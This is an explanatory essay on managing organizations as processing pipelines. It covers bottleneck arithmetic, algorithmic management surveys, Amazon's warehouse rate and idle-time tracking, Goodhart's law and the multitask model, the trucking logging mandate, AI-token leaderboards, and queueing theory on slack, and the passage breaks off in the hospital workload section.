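# Risks of optimizing human institutions as if they were computational pipelines

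## What it means to run an organization as a pipeline

In computing, a pipeline is a chain of processing steps in which each step works on the output of the one before. Some organizations now run in much the same way. Software breaks the work into small tasks, sends each task to whoever is free, times it and scores the result. Warehouses, delivery networks and ride-hailing companies are the best-known examples, and some software firms have moved in the same direction. This design is based on the pipeline view, which treats an organization as a chain of processing steps whose purpose is to move as much work through as possible. Supporters credit it with cheap, fast and even-handed service, while critics blame it for injuries, stress, missed errors and decisions that nobody will answer for.

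### A packing line

A small packing line might have five stations with one worker at each. The first worker picks the goods for an order (40 seconds), the second checks them against the order (30), the third boxes them (60), the fourth labels the box (20) and the fifth loads it onto a van (30). These times are invented, but the method is standard. Dietl (2024) works through a dozen lines of this kind in *Services & Operations Management*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Zurich.

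Packing is the bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole chain. A box leaves the line once a minute however fast the other four people work, so throughput, the amount of work finished per unit of time, is 60 orders an hour. Latency, the time one job takes to pass through, is the sum of the five steps, or three minutes if nothing has to wait. Utilization, the share of available working time that tasks fill, is 100% for the packer, 67% for the picker, 50% each for the checker and the loader, and 33% for the labeler, for an average of 60%.

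Throughput and latency are easy to confuse, especially because operations textbooks call latency "throughput time". Dietl illustrates the difference with a tunnel that takes every car 40 minutes to drive through. If a car comes out every two minutes instead of every 20, the tunnel holds twenty cars instead of two. Throughput is ten times higher, but latency is still 40 minutes.

Suppose the company hires a second packer. The two packers together finish a box every 30 seconds, so picking, at 40 seconds, becomes the new bottleneck. Throughput rises to 90 orders an hour, and average utilization rises to 75%. Six people now ship 90 orders an hour where five shipped 60, so each order takes a fifth less labor. The company could instead keep one packer and give labeling and loading to a single person. Those two jobs together take 50 seconds, still less than packing, so four people could ship the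 same 60 orders an hour, again with a fifth less labor per order.

Business students learn to deal with idle labor either by cutting it or by finding a use for it. *Glossary of Basic Definitions in Process Analysis* (Rajaram, 2004) reviews the case of two roommates who bake cookies to order, one of whom has nothing to do for six minutes in every ten. The first improvement it lists is "Fire Roommate", which reduces output over four hours from 22 dozen to 18 but raises earnings per hour of labor from about $9.08 to $14.85. The second is to keep the roommate and rent another oven for $20 a night, which raises output to 42 dozen and earnings per hour of labor to about $14.83. Because the hourly earnings are nearly equal, the calculation is not in itself a reason to dismiss the roommate. It shows where time is unused, and somebody still has to decide whether to let the person go or find them something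 useful to do.

### People as parts of the line

These calculations represent a worker as a number of seconds, just as an engineer's calculations represent a processor. One of Dietl's exercises has four stations that take 5, 3, 2.5 and 4 minutes, and the line makes 12 units an hour. Adding a fifth worker who can do every job and moves between the two slowest stations raises capacity to 20 an hour, with the five workers busy about 97% of the time. In the exercise, moving between stations takes no time. That is a fair simplification for a classroom and roughly true of a computing task that moves between servers, but it is less true of a person who has to walk across a building, find the right tools and pick up a job halfway through.

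In the pipeline view, a manager's job is to tell the floating worker where to go. The manager acts as a router, taking in information about queues and sending out instructions. If that were the whole job, a program could do it, and companies have acted on this idea. Amazon uses load-balancing software in its warehouses, and the payments company Block has published an essay on hierarchy along these lines. The calculation leaves out other work that supervisors do, such as teaching a new packer to lift, settling a quarrel or noticing that someone is limping.

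The checker fares worse, because checking adds 30 seconds to every order and produces no boxes. If the company removes the checking station, latency falls from 180 seconds to 150 and the company saves one wage. Throughput doesn't change, because the checker was never the bottleneck. The line's own figures show only a gain, because any cost appears later, as returned parcels in another department's accounts.

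The labeler is idle for 40 seconds of every minute. Rajaram defines idle time as time "not doing useful work" and calculates it the same way for a person as for an oven, by subtracting the time the step needs from the time the bottleneck needs. This counts the labeler's pause as unused capacity, even though a person, unlike an oven, gets tired and may use those seconds to rest, tidy up or spot a torn box.

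### Four older relatives

Some of this is old. Bureaucracy also divides work into steps and treats the person in the post as replaceable. The sociologist Max Weber described it in the early twentieth century as administration by fixed rules, written files and defined offices. The main aim of bureaucracy is to treat like cases alike, and a good bureaucrat will hold up a file for a week to do that, while a pipeline manager would count the week as latency.

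Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, timed workers with a stopwatch and published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911. He wanted managers to find the best way to do each task and workers to follow it. The pipeline view also involves timing work, but it focuses on flow through the whole chain and puts little emphasis on perfecting a step that is not the bottleneck. Henry Ford's moving assembly line, which began running in 1913, came closer to this view because the belt set the pace. The economist Richard Edwards wrote that "the worker became nearly as much locked in place as the machinery".

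Toyota developed its production system in the decades after the Second World War, and Western researchers later named the approach lean production. People often confuse lean with running an organization as a pipeline because both focus on flow and reducing waste. But Toyota considered overproduction a serious waste, so workers were supposed to wait rather than build parts the next station did not need. They also had the authority to stop the line when something looked wrong. Toyota did not aim for high utilization at every station, so an organization that borrows its vocabulary while filling every minute has adopted only part of its system.

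Running an organization as a pipeline is also different from automating it. Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025), in *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, quote a definition of automation as "the replacement of labour input by machine input" for some types of task. A conveyor belt, for example, replaces the work of carrying. An organization run as a pipeline may keep every packer and driver and automate only the supervisor's job.

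### Algorithmic management

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term algorithmic management for "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional arrangements that support them. It studied Uber and Lyft, then young companies, where a few managers in each city oversaw hundreds or thousands of drivers. The app did three parts of a manager's job. It assigned rides, giving a driver about 15 seconds to accept, informed drivers with a colored map of the areas where high demand had pushed up fares, and evaluated them by passengers' star ratings and the share of requests they accepted. The study drew on 21 interviews with drivers and 12 with passengers, plus forum posts and company documents, which is enough to describe what working under such a system is like but not how most drivers fare.

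Five years later, the concept had spread beyond ride-hailing. In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed research from several disciplines and grouped their findings under three things that Edwards had said every employer must do: direct, evaluate and discipline workers. They listed two mechanisms under each and called the six mechanisms the "6 Rs".

Employers use software to direct workers by recommending and restricting. Software recommends when it suggests a course of action. At one retail technology company, a program analyzed buyers' past decisions to propose more profitable ones. Software restricts when it limits what workers can see or do. Food-delivery apps, for example, let couriers choose only among the shifts and orders on the screen, and couriers can't know what else was available.

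Organizations run this way evaluate workers by recording what they do and rating them. In trucking, fleet systems log speed, braking, idling time and lane departures. In one large warehouse operation, handheld scanners supplied data for a running score for each worker, and the system alerted a manager when a score stayed low. Ratings reduce such data, or the opinions of customers and colleagues, to a number. One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" score and gave high scorers better access to further projects.

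Organizations run this way discipline workers by replacing and rewarding them. Ride-hailing platforms could block drivers whose average rating or acceptance rate fell too low, and draw on a large pool of others. Organizations can also reward workers in real time, often with points and other game-design techniques.

A bureaucracy also has rules, appraisals and dismissals, but Kellogg and colleagues argue that the newer systems collect far more data, respond at once, adjust to what people do and are harder to see into. With a scanner, for example, a warehouse picker can get feedback on the last minute of work instead of waiting for an annual review.

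Algorithmic management is usually only partly automatic. *Algorithmic Management*, a short review of the field, takes three levels of automation from the sociologist Alex Wood. At the "conditional" level, human managers step in when the system prompts them. At the "high" level, the system runs without them, and at the "full" level, they cannot intervene. Most known cases are conditional, and ride-hailing is a rare example of the high level. In warehouses, managers still encourage and reprimand people, but often because software has prompted them to.

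Algorithmic management is a tool, whereas the pipeline view is a way of thinking about what an organization is for. A hospital that uses a program to divide night shifts fairly is using algorithmic management without taking the pipeline view. Ford's assembly line came close to the pipeline view without any software.

### How common it is

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development conducted a telephone survey of 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Interviewers asked about 15 uses of software: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. A firm counted as an adopter if it used software in at least one of these ways.

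The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that, by that standard, 90% of American firms had adopted algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The European rates ranged from 76% in Italy to 81% in France. American firms commonly had all three kinds of tool, but in Europe 69% of firms had tools that instruct, 67% had tools that monitor and only 35% had tools that evaluate. Across all six countries, fewer firms used the software to sanction poor performance (14%) than to reward good performance (23%).

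These numbers are high in large part because the definition includes software that collects data on workers without processing it, such as a program that logs working hours. Surveys that ask narrower questions find much lower figures. Riso and colleagues cite a 2024 European survey of more than 41,000 workplaces, small ones included, in which 9% used machines or software to allocate tasks or working time automatically and 7% to monitor performance or behavior. Employees' reports fall in between. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, reports that 19% of EU employees said a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one sets their hours.

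There is no real contradiction, since a firm can own a tool that affects few of its staff. Over three-quarters of managers in the US said that their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, which is more telling than the 90% figure. But both figures measure which tools firms have, and no survey of software can show whether a company regards its people as processing steps, so the 90% does not mean that nine in ten American firms are run as pipelines.

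### The case for the pipeline view

One argument for running an organization as a pipeline is that it can lower prices. On the packing line, each order takes a fifth less labor, and where companies compete, part of that saving should reach customers. Even tiny time savings matter at scale. Kellogg and colleagues report that the delivery company UPS estimated that saving one minute per driver per day was worth almost $15 million.

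At its best, pipeline thinking gets urgent help to people sooner. Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counselors, used to take 120 seconds to respond to high-risk texters. Analysis by its software showed that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more predictive of a need for emergency aid than the word "suicide", and the software began moving messages with "ibuprofen" up the queue. That response time fell to 39 seconds. The improvement came from ordering the queue better, not from making the volunteers hurry.

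Fairness is another reason to let software manage people, since a human supervisor may save the good shifts for friends. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) lists greater consistency and objectivity among the possible gains. Among managers who use the tools, those in the United States commonly believe that software reduces bias in decisions, while those in Europe and Japan are more likely to see no effect or an increase. Software applies even a bad rule to everyone, and a system that learns from past decisions can learn the discrimination in them. Still, Kellogg and colleagues concede that researchers have mostly lacked a comparison with how the older, human process treated the same people, which would settle whether software is fairer.

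Some workers also like the arrangement. Drivers interviewed by Lee and colleagues named flexibility as a main attraction, because they could switch the app on for the commute home or do chores while waiting for a request. Lindsey Cameron, a management scholar interviewed in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?*, coined the phrase "good bad job" for work that looks precarious from outside but attracts the people who do it. Cameron adds that the small choices an app offers also serve the company, because they keep workers online. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their own decisions, mostly because they had more information and could decide faster. These are self-assessments, so they do not establish that the decisions were better.

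### Six assumptions

The packing-line calculations are a good guide to running a real organization only if several things are true of the people in it. The list below is a reconstruction, since no company has published these assumptions as a creed, and few managers would agree with all of them.

1. The measures capture the work. Orders per hour are close enough to what the company wants, and whatever the scanner misses does not matter much.
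2. Idle time is waste. The labeler's 40 seconds are worth nothing until somebody fills them.
3. People can keep a machine's pace. A packer who needs 60 seconds at nine in the morning will need 60 seconds in the tenth hour of a shift, and again the next day, without getting hurt.
4. Departures from the plan are noise. If a picker ignores an instruction, the picker is wrong, and the likely remedy is tighter control. It is not that the picker has seen something the software has no data on.
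5. Checks are only delay. Errors are so rare, or so cheap to put right afterwards, that looking for them costs more than it saves.
6. Managers only carry information. Once software can carry it faster, nothing else goes missing with the manager.

These are factual claims, and they can be true of one workplace and false of another. Counting labels measures labeling fairly well but nursing poorly. A mistake in an unchecked order for socks is a nuisance, but one in an unchecked order for insulin can seriously harm a patient.

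Even if all six held, there might be no one who answers for the result. People are accountable for a decision when they must explain it to others who can question it and impose consequences. On the old packing line, a customer who received the wrong box could complain to a supervisor, who could ask the checker what had happened. If the company has removed both of them, the picker was following instructions on a screen, and those instructions came from a rule that an outside vendor may have supplied. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who use algorithmic management reported that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision turned out wrong, and no other concern was more common.

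## Measured targets and the work they leave out

A scanner can record that a packer sealed a box, but not whether the glass inside will survive the journey. A company that counts sealed boxes is using a proxy measure, a countable quantity that stands in for the result the company wants. Amazon's warehouses are a good place to test whether such measures capture the work, because both the company and its critics have described the system in detail.

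### Rate, takt time and time off task

The fullest public account is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which deals with labor and which Bernie Sanders then chaired. The staff heard from nearly 500 workers and conducted 135 interviews, and Amazon gave them 285 documents. People who volunteer to talk to a Senate inquiry are not a random sample, so the account is better evidence of how the measures work than of how the average employee fares under them.

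Amazon's basic measure is "rate", the number of units a worker handles per hour. Workers who stow goods on robotic shelves said managers expected 220 to 350 units an hour. The range for pickers was 350 to 450. Most of those who fed small packages into a heat-sealing machine said 600, which is one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Managers post these numbers on whiteboards or send them to workers' screens. One packer received a message saying that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour since six that morning and ranked eighth out of 63.

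In manufacturing, takt time is the pace a factory must keep to meet customer demand. Amazon uses the term for the seconds between one scan and the next. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over a whole shift, and another had to average seven. Time spent on restroom trips, machine faults and conversations counts toward the average. Someone who normally takes 12 seconds per scan and loses ten minutes to a jammed conveyor needs almost two hours of uninterrupted work to bring the average back to 13. At a warehouse near St. Louis, a card allowed a packer 37 seconds per box, whether the box held one item or thirty.

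Amazon also measures inactivity. "Unknown idle time" covers periods when a worker is logged on but inactive, or is logged off for a total of 30 minutes or more without a valid reason. When it passes an hour in one shift, Amazon records "time off task". In December 2023, a worker with 48 minutes of unknown idle time told a manager that the cause was several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes, for the walk there and back, and issued a written warning over the other 34. (France's data-protection regulator has fined Amazon's warehouse business there over idle-time tracking, among other things.)

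Software then compares each worker's weekly performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and flags the slowest 5% for possible discipline. The process applies to entry-level staff with at least 160 hours on the job. Repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal, though Amazon says this is rare. The company suspended the process in March 2020, when the pandemic began, brought it back that October for the slowest 3%, and later returned to 5%.

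Some workers are always in the slowest 5%, however fast everyone works. In 2020, Amazon's software flagged these workers only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less, so it might have flagged nobody in a building where everyone more or less kept up. The committee's staff could not establish whether that second condition still applies, and the system is much more threatening without it.

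Besides speed, Amazon tracks errors, such as scanning the wrong item, and disciplines workers who make too many. But an internal chart covering 2019 and the first half of 2020 shows that write-ups for speed were by far the most common kind. In at least several warehouses, junior managers also have to speak to the slowest workers every day. One of their checklists includes whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen.

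### Whether these are quotas

Amazon has repeatedly denied having quotas. In a 2020 letter to members of Congress, it described "target performance expectations" instead. In 2022 it said, "It's a misconception that Amazon has quotas. We do not," and in June 2024 it said that it had no "fixed quotas". The Senate HELP Committee's staff call this a word game.

Amazon replied that its expectations reflect what a site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for things like the season, and that the vast majority of workers meet them. It also pointed out that the 135 interviewees are a tiny share of its US workforce of more than 800,000.

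Whether Amazon has quotas depends on the definition. It may well have none if a quota is one fixed number that applies everywhere, since the Senate staff themselves found that expectations varied between buildings and from week to week. But if a quota is a speed that workers risk discipline for missing, the whiteboards and written warnings are hard to describe as anything else. Basing the expectation on the team's recent performance may even make it more demanding over time, because workers who speed up to stay out of the bottom 5% raise the team's average, which raises the next expectation.

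### Work the scanner misses

For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 Amazon workers from 16 warehouses and studied the forums where such workers share their experiences. The interviewees divided their work into "direct" labor (receiving, stowing, picking and packing) and "indirect" labor (such as restocking stations, clearing away empty bins or teaching new hires). The computer tracks only direct labor. Workers who train colleagues have to type in a special code, because otherwise the system would show them as doing nothing.

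The workers also described ways to improve their numbers without doing more work. A stower with ten copies of a book can lower the recorded takt time by scanning one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then putting the whole pile away at once. A picker with a badly spread-out route can log out for five minutes, until the software gives the route to somebody else. Some pickers start with a large batch of chocolate bars to build up their rate, which leaves time for slower items such as popcorn machines. Others get a nearby coworker to scan an item for them while they are in the restroom.

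Cheon and Erickson point out that most of these tricks suit management, since they keep rates high. Some may also save effort. But a manager who compares two stowers' takt times can't tell whether the faster one is better at stowing or at scanning.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described this problem in the 1970s, and people often treat their laws as one. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was writing about monetary policy in 1975. Governments had noticed stable statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, and had tried to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart's law is that such a relationship tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

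Around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell was writing about how governments evaluate social programs. Campbell's law is that the more decisions depend on a number, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was school tests. Under normal teaching, scores can be a fair guide to what pupils know, but if the scores become the goal, teachers start to teach to the test.

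Goodhart's law is about information, while Campbell's is also about damage to the work. Some of the workers Cheon and Erickson interviewed had found that if they opened a menu on their workstation, a restroom break didn't count toward the time since their last scan. That makes the timer less informative, but no customer is worse off. But if a stower miscounts the pile of books, the stock records are wrong, and if a picker dodges a bad route, a colleague has to walk it. A company can often deal with the first kind of problem by improving the sensor, but for the second it usually has to change what depends on the number.

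According to both laws, a measure will get worse under pressure, but unlike laws of physics, neither can be used to calculate how much worse or how soon.

### Dividing effort between two kinds of work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a more exact account in 1991, known as the multitask model. A worker divides limited attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly or not at all. Rewarding measured results encourages the worker to try harder, but it also steers the worker toward whatever the employer measures. If the tasks compete for the same hours, each extra dollar of reward for the measured task increases the pay the worker gives up by spending time on the unmeasured one.

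Even a packer who follows the incentives honestly will spend less time padding fragile goods. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a flat wage, even when it can measure part of the job well, provided that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Another option is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to some workers under strong incentives and the rest to others under weak ones.

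A small example shows how the count can rise while the value falls. Suppose a packer has ten units of effort to divide between counted work, *m*, such as sealing boxes, and uncounted work, *u*, such as padding the contents and helping a new colleague. Let the value to the company be 2√(*mu*), an invented formula in which each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other.

| Counted work (*m*) | Uncounted work (*u*) | Change in the count | Value | Change in value |
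|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | – | 10.0 | – |
| 6 | 4 | +20% | 9.8 | −2% |
| 7 | 3 | +40% | 9.2 | −8% |
| 8 | 2 | +60% | 8.0 | −20% |
| 9 | 1 | +80% | 6.0 | −40% |

When the packer moves from an even split to a nine-to-one split, the count rises by 80% and the value falls by 40%. A manager who sees only the count would think the target was working very well.

The first step raises the count by a fifth and lowers the value by only 2%. A mild target could easily make up for that loss if it also made people work a little harder. With effort split nine and one, the packer would need almost 17 units of effort instead of ten to restore the original value. In this model, then, the danger comes mostly from strong targets, and mild ones need not be harmful.

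The result also depends on the formula. If the value were *m* + *u*, it would be 10 at every split, and the company would lose nothing by ignoring the uncounted work. That may be roughly true of labeling but not of nursing, where the quick, countable tasks are worth little if nobody has noticed that the patient is getting worse.

### What truck drivers did when the clock became strict

A US rule on truck drivers' hours allows a better test than interviews do, because it took effect on a known date and changed what the authorities could measure. On December 18, 2017, the government began requiring nearly all semi-trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which record working hours and are much harder to falsify than paper logbooks. The aim was to reduce the number of exhausted drivers on the road. The Department of Transportation had estimated that a mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and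 26 deaths a year.

*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking firms, which had mostly waited until the deadline to install the devices, with eight large firms that had installed them years earlier. Anything that affected the whole industry, such as a boom in freight, should have shown up in both groups. The data covered about four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

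Drivers improved on what the devices measured. Firms with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, a summary of the paper. But they also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large ones and may have increased.

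The three researchers had already published some of the underlying counts in *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019). Inspections of independent owner-operators found an intentional hours violation 10.6% of the time before the mandate, 8.0% in the first months, when enforcement was light, and 6.0% once enforcement became strict. Over the same period, these drivers' unsafe-driving violations rose 43%, from 248 a week to 356, while those at the large firms rose 6.5%. These figures are raw, without the paper's statistical adjustments.

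Their explanation is that most of these drivers are paid by how much they haul. A driver who had been quietly working an extra hour could no longer do so, and could make up some of the lost income only by going faster. The researchers call this "offense displacement", a criminology term for offenders switching to something the police are not watching. It is also close to what the multitask model predicts, and it suggests that the problem lay partly in how drivers were paid, not just in the device. If they had been on an hourly wage, a strict limit on hours would have given them no reason to speed.

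The evidence on speeding is stronger than the evidence on crashes, which mainly shows that an expected improvement did not appear. Small and large trucking firms also differ in many ways besides when they bought the devices. FreightWaves' trade-press article *DOT* quotes a later federal report as saying that "confounding factors" make it difficult to isolate the mandate's effect on safety. Still, the rule would have looked like a clear success to anyone who judged it by hours violations alone.

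### Counting code and tokens

Programming is harder to measure than driving, partly because a good programmer may spend a day deleting code. Andy Hertzfeld, who worked on the first Macintosh, recalls that in 1982 Apple's managers asked programmers to report each week how many lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it shorter and about six times faster, so he reported minus 2,000 lines.

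Counting merged changes, the edits a team has accepted into its shared code, avoids that absurdity because a deletion counts as a change too. But a programmer can split one change into five, and the credit goes to the author, not to the colleague who spent an afternoon reviewing it. AI coding tools weaken both measures because they make code so easy to produce. Somebody still has to read that code, which is often longer than it needs to be, as Harvey (2026) remarks in *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website*.

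In 2025 and 2026 several technology firms started measuring how much their staff used AI. Harvey reports that Amazon set an 80% target for the use of its AI tools and had dashboards showing whether engineers met a daily minimum. Meta told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation the following year. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Meta factored AI use into performance reviews.

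Some companies counted tokens, the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that these colleagues used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost the company more than $1.4 million. Some people had left AI agents running for hours just to raise their totals.

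Amazon's staff behaved in much the same way. Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, cites a *Financial Times* report that employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Amazon had told them that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were looking anyway. In 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, one employee said they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. A target can evidently have this effect without a formal reward if people believe that someone important is tracking it.

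There was a reasonable case for the policy. Gil Luria, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, thinks AI tools are very powerful but that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". That may be true, but it describes only one engineer, and an unusually good engineer may use a lot of tokens because they have a lot of good work to do. Telling everyone else to use as many tokens would not make them equally good.

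Tokens are also an odd target to maximize because they are a cost. Lines of code are at least a kind of product, but a company that ranks people by tokens is ranking them by how much of its money they spend. This soon became obvious from the bills. The Claudeonomics page came down in April 2026, two days after the press reported on it, and Meta says the employee who built it decided to remove it. By mid-June Amazon had also dropped its leaderboard, saying it had achieved its goal of getting people to use the tools.

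Several employers then went from encouraging AI use to limiting it. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, names Meta, Uber and AT&T among the firms that capped employees' use, and Landymore puts Uber's cap at $1,500 a month per employee. In late July, O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*, reported that costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. A cap at least treats tokens as an expense, but a flat cap will also limit some employees whose use was worth the money.

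The episode lasted little more than a year, and the firms involved could see the waste on an invoice. A hospital or school that sets a bad target may take much longer to notice the problem, because the attention a patient or pupil didn't get doesn't appear on any invoice.

### Are a supervisor's impressions any better?

None of these cases shows that employers would do better without measuring anything. A supervisor in charge of 60 packers can't watch them all and may remember only the last bad day or favor a friend. A worker whose boss has a vague feeling that they are slow can argue back more easily if there is a recorded rate to point to. The University of Arkansas summary acknowledges that many studies have found that electronic monitoring reduces absenteeism, shirking and fraud, and sometimes improves unmonitored behavior.

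Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), however, pooled 94 samples of workers in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance overall. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, reported that monitoring without an explicit purpose brought no gain in performance, and that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive.

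An earlier meta-analysis by Carroll (2006) was more favorable, finding a positive correlation between monitoring and performance, but it looked at monitoring as a way of giving people feedback, which is only one of its uses. Laboratory experiments have also tended to find that monitoring helps people with simple tasks. These results may be compatible, because telling people how they are doing at a simple job can help them, while recording everything they do may achieve nothing. Even the favorable studies could overstate the benefit if they judged performance by the same count the employer was monitoring, since they would then miss any loss in uncounted work.

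Managers' impressions of workers usually affect the numbers, so companies rarely choose between the two. At Amazon, a manager decides whether a gap in the record was the worker's fault. The system wrongly showed one of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees as being on break for an hour. The interviewee avoided trouble because of a good relationship with management, and thought others might not be so lucky. Another said that managers edited the records to hide hours that would make their own figures look bad. Favoritism can continue after a company introduces scanners, and it is harder to spot when it affects a number that looks objective.

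The better answer to the objection is that a company can keep a measure but attach weaker rewards and penalties to it. In the multitask model, the weaker these are, the less effort they draw away from uncounted work. A low rate is a good reason for a supervisor to ask a worker what is wrong, but not for software to start disciplinary proceedings, since the cause may be a broken conveyor, a run of popcorn machines or a morning spent teaching someone new.

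## Slack: when spare time is waste and when it is needed

The labeler on the packing line is idle for 40 seconds of every minute, and a manager who takes the pipeline view will want to fill that time with other work. There is little reason not to on that line, because every order takes the same time and arrives exactly when the picker is ready. In a real warehouse, orders come in bunches, boxes jam and people go home sick. Whether the 40 seconds are waste depends largely on how often these things happen.

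### What slack is

Slack is time, staff or stock beyond what the planned workload needs. The idea comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which defined it more broadly, as the gap between a firm's resources and the payments it must make to keep its workers, owners, suppliers and other partners from leaving. That definition includes generous salaries as well as spare hours. Cyert and March thought that firms rarely plan slack. It builds up in good years, when nobody is looking hard for savings, and in bad years the firm can cut it before cutting anything vital.

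Buffer stock is one form of slack. A bin of half-finished parts between two machines lets the second keep running while somebody repairs the first. Redundancy is a second way to do the same job in case the first fails. It need not involve idle time, since two pharmacists who both check every prescription may be busy all day. Waste is a resource that nobody would miss on an ordinary day or a bad one, but on an ordinary day it looks the same as slack.

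### Why queues grow faster than output

Nobody can store idle minutes. If a packer has nothing to do at ten o'clock and three orders arrive together at eleven, the free time at ten is no help, and two of the orders have to wait. Queues therefore form even where people have enough time, on average, for all the work. In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait:

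*W* ≈ [*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)] × [(*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²) / 2] × *τ*

*W* is the average time a task waits before anyone starts on it, *ρ* (rho) is utilization written as a fraction, and *τ* (tau) is the average time a task takes. The two *c* terms measure variation. The first, *c*ₐ, is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average, and *c*ₛ is the same ratio for the times tasks take. Each is 0 when there is no variation. For arrivals at random moments, such as phone calls from unconnected customers, *c*ₐ is typically 1.

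Suppose the average task takes ten minutes and both variation terms equal 1, so the middle factor is also 1. At 80% utilization, the first factor is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so the average wait is 40 minutes.

| Utilization | Tasks finished per hour | Average wait (minutes) | Paid minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 40 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 90 | 11.1 |
| 95% | 5.7 | 190 | 10.5 |

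Raising utilization from 80% to 95% increases output by 19% but makes the wait almost five times as long. A manager who watches only the last column will see steady improvement and miss the longer wait.

Steadier work can replace slack. If both *c* terms fall from 1 to 0.5, their squares fall to 0.25, and the wait at 90% utilization drops from 90 minutes to 22.5. With no variation, there is no wait as long as utilization stays below 100%. The packing line has no variation, so spare time has no value in its calculations.

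Waits can even get longer while utilization falls. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show how this can happen in offices where an AI drafts the work and people check it. In an invented example, staff used to spend ten minutes on an insurance claim, without much variation (a *c*ₛ² of 0.25). Claims arrived at random and kept staff busy 80% of the time, and the average claim waited 25 minutes. Now an AI writes a draft and a person checks it in four minutes, but one claim in 20 contains an error that gets past the check and takes 80 minutes to put right. The average claim now needs only eight minutes of human time, and staff are busy only 64% of the time. But the average wait rises to 41 minutes, because other claims get stuck behind the few that need correcting.

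Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. Such tools can still shorten waits in other conditions. If the same staff had been busy 95% of the time to begin with, the AI would have cut the average wait from 119 minutes to 73.

Kingman's formula gives only a long-run average for one queue and one server, which can be a person or a team that works as one. The review *Diffusion approximation for stationary analysis of queues and their networks* (2014) explains that Kingman derived it for heavy traffic, meaning utilization close to 100%, using only averages and variances. The formula is exact when tasks arrive completely at random, as in the examples above. Otherwise it is more accurate for a busy office than for a quiet one. Lunchtime rushes, customers who give up and a few enormous tasks all require other methods, and *Operational Research* (2023) surveys many of them.

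The limit to one server matters most in practice. If ten packers share a single queue and each is busy 90% of the time, the average wait for the same ten-minute tasks is just under seven minutes, compared with 90 for a single packer, because the next task goes to whichever packer is free first. Larger workplaces and those with good dispatching software therefore have a real advantage, and no single utilization figure is safe or reckless for every workplace.

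### What people do when the queue gets long

The formula treats a task as taking the same time whether 50 others are waiting or none, which is reasonable for a machine. Kc and Terwiesch (2009) note in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* that models of hospital queues usually assume the same of doctors and nurses. They tested this assumption with the records of a large American teaching hospital.

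They began with about 17,000 trips by porters, who move patients around the hospital. The average trip took 13 minutes, and the porters were busy about three-quarters of the time. When the load rose by 20%, trips became about 3% faster. In a busy system, even a small increase in speed can shorten waits considerably. In the ten-minute example, working 3% faster at 90% utilization cuts the average wait from 90 minutes to 67. A manager who pushes staff to work faster during a bad hour will often get shorter waits.

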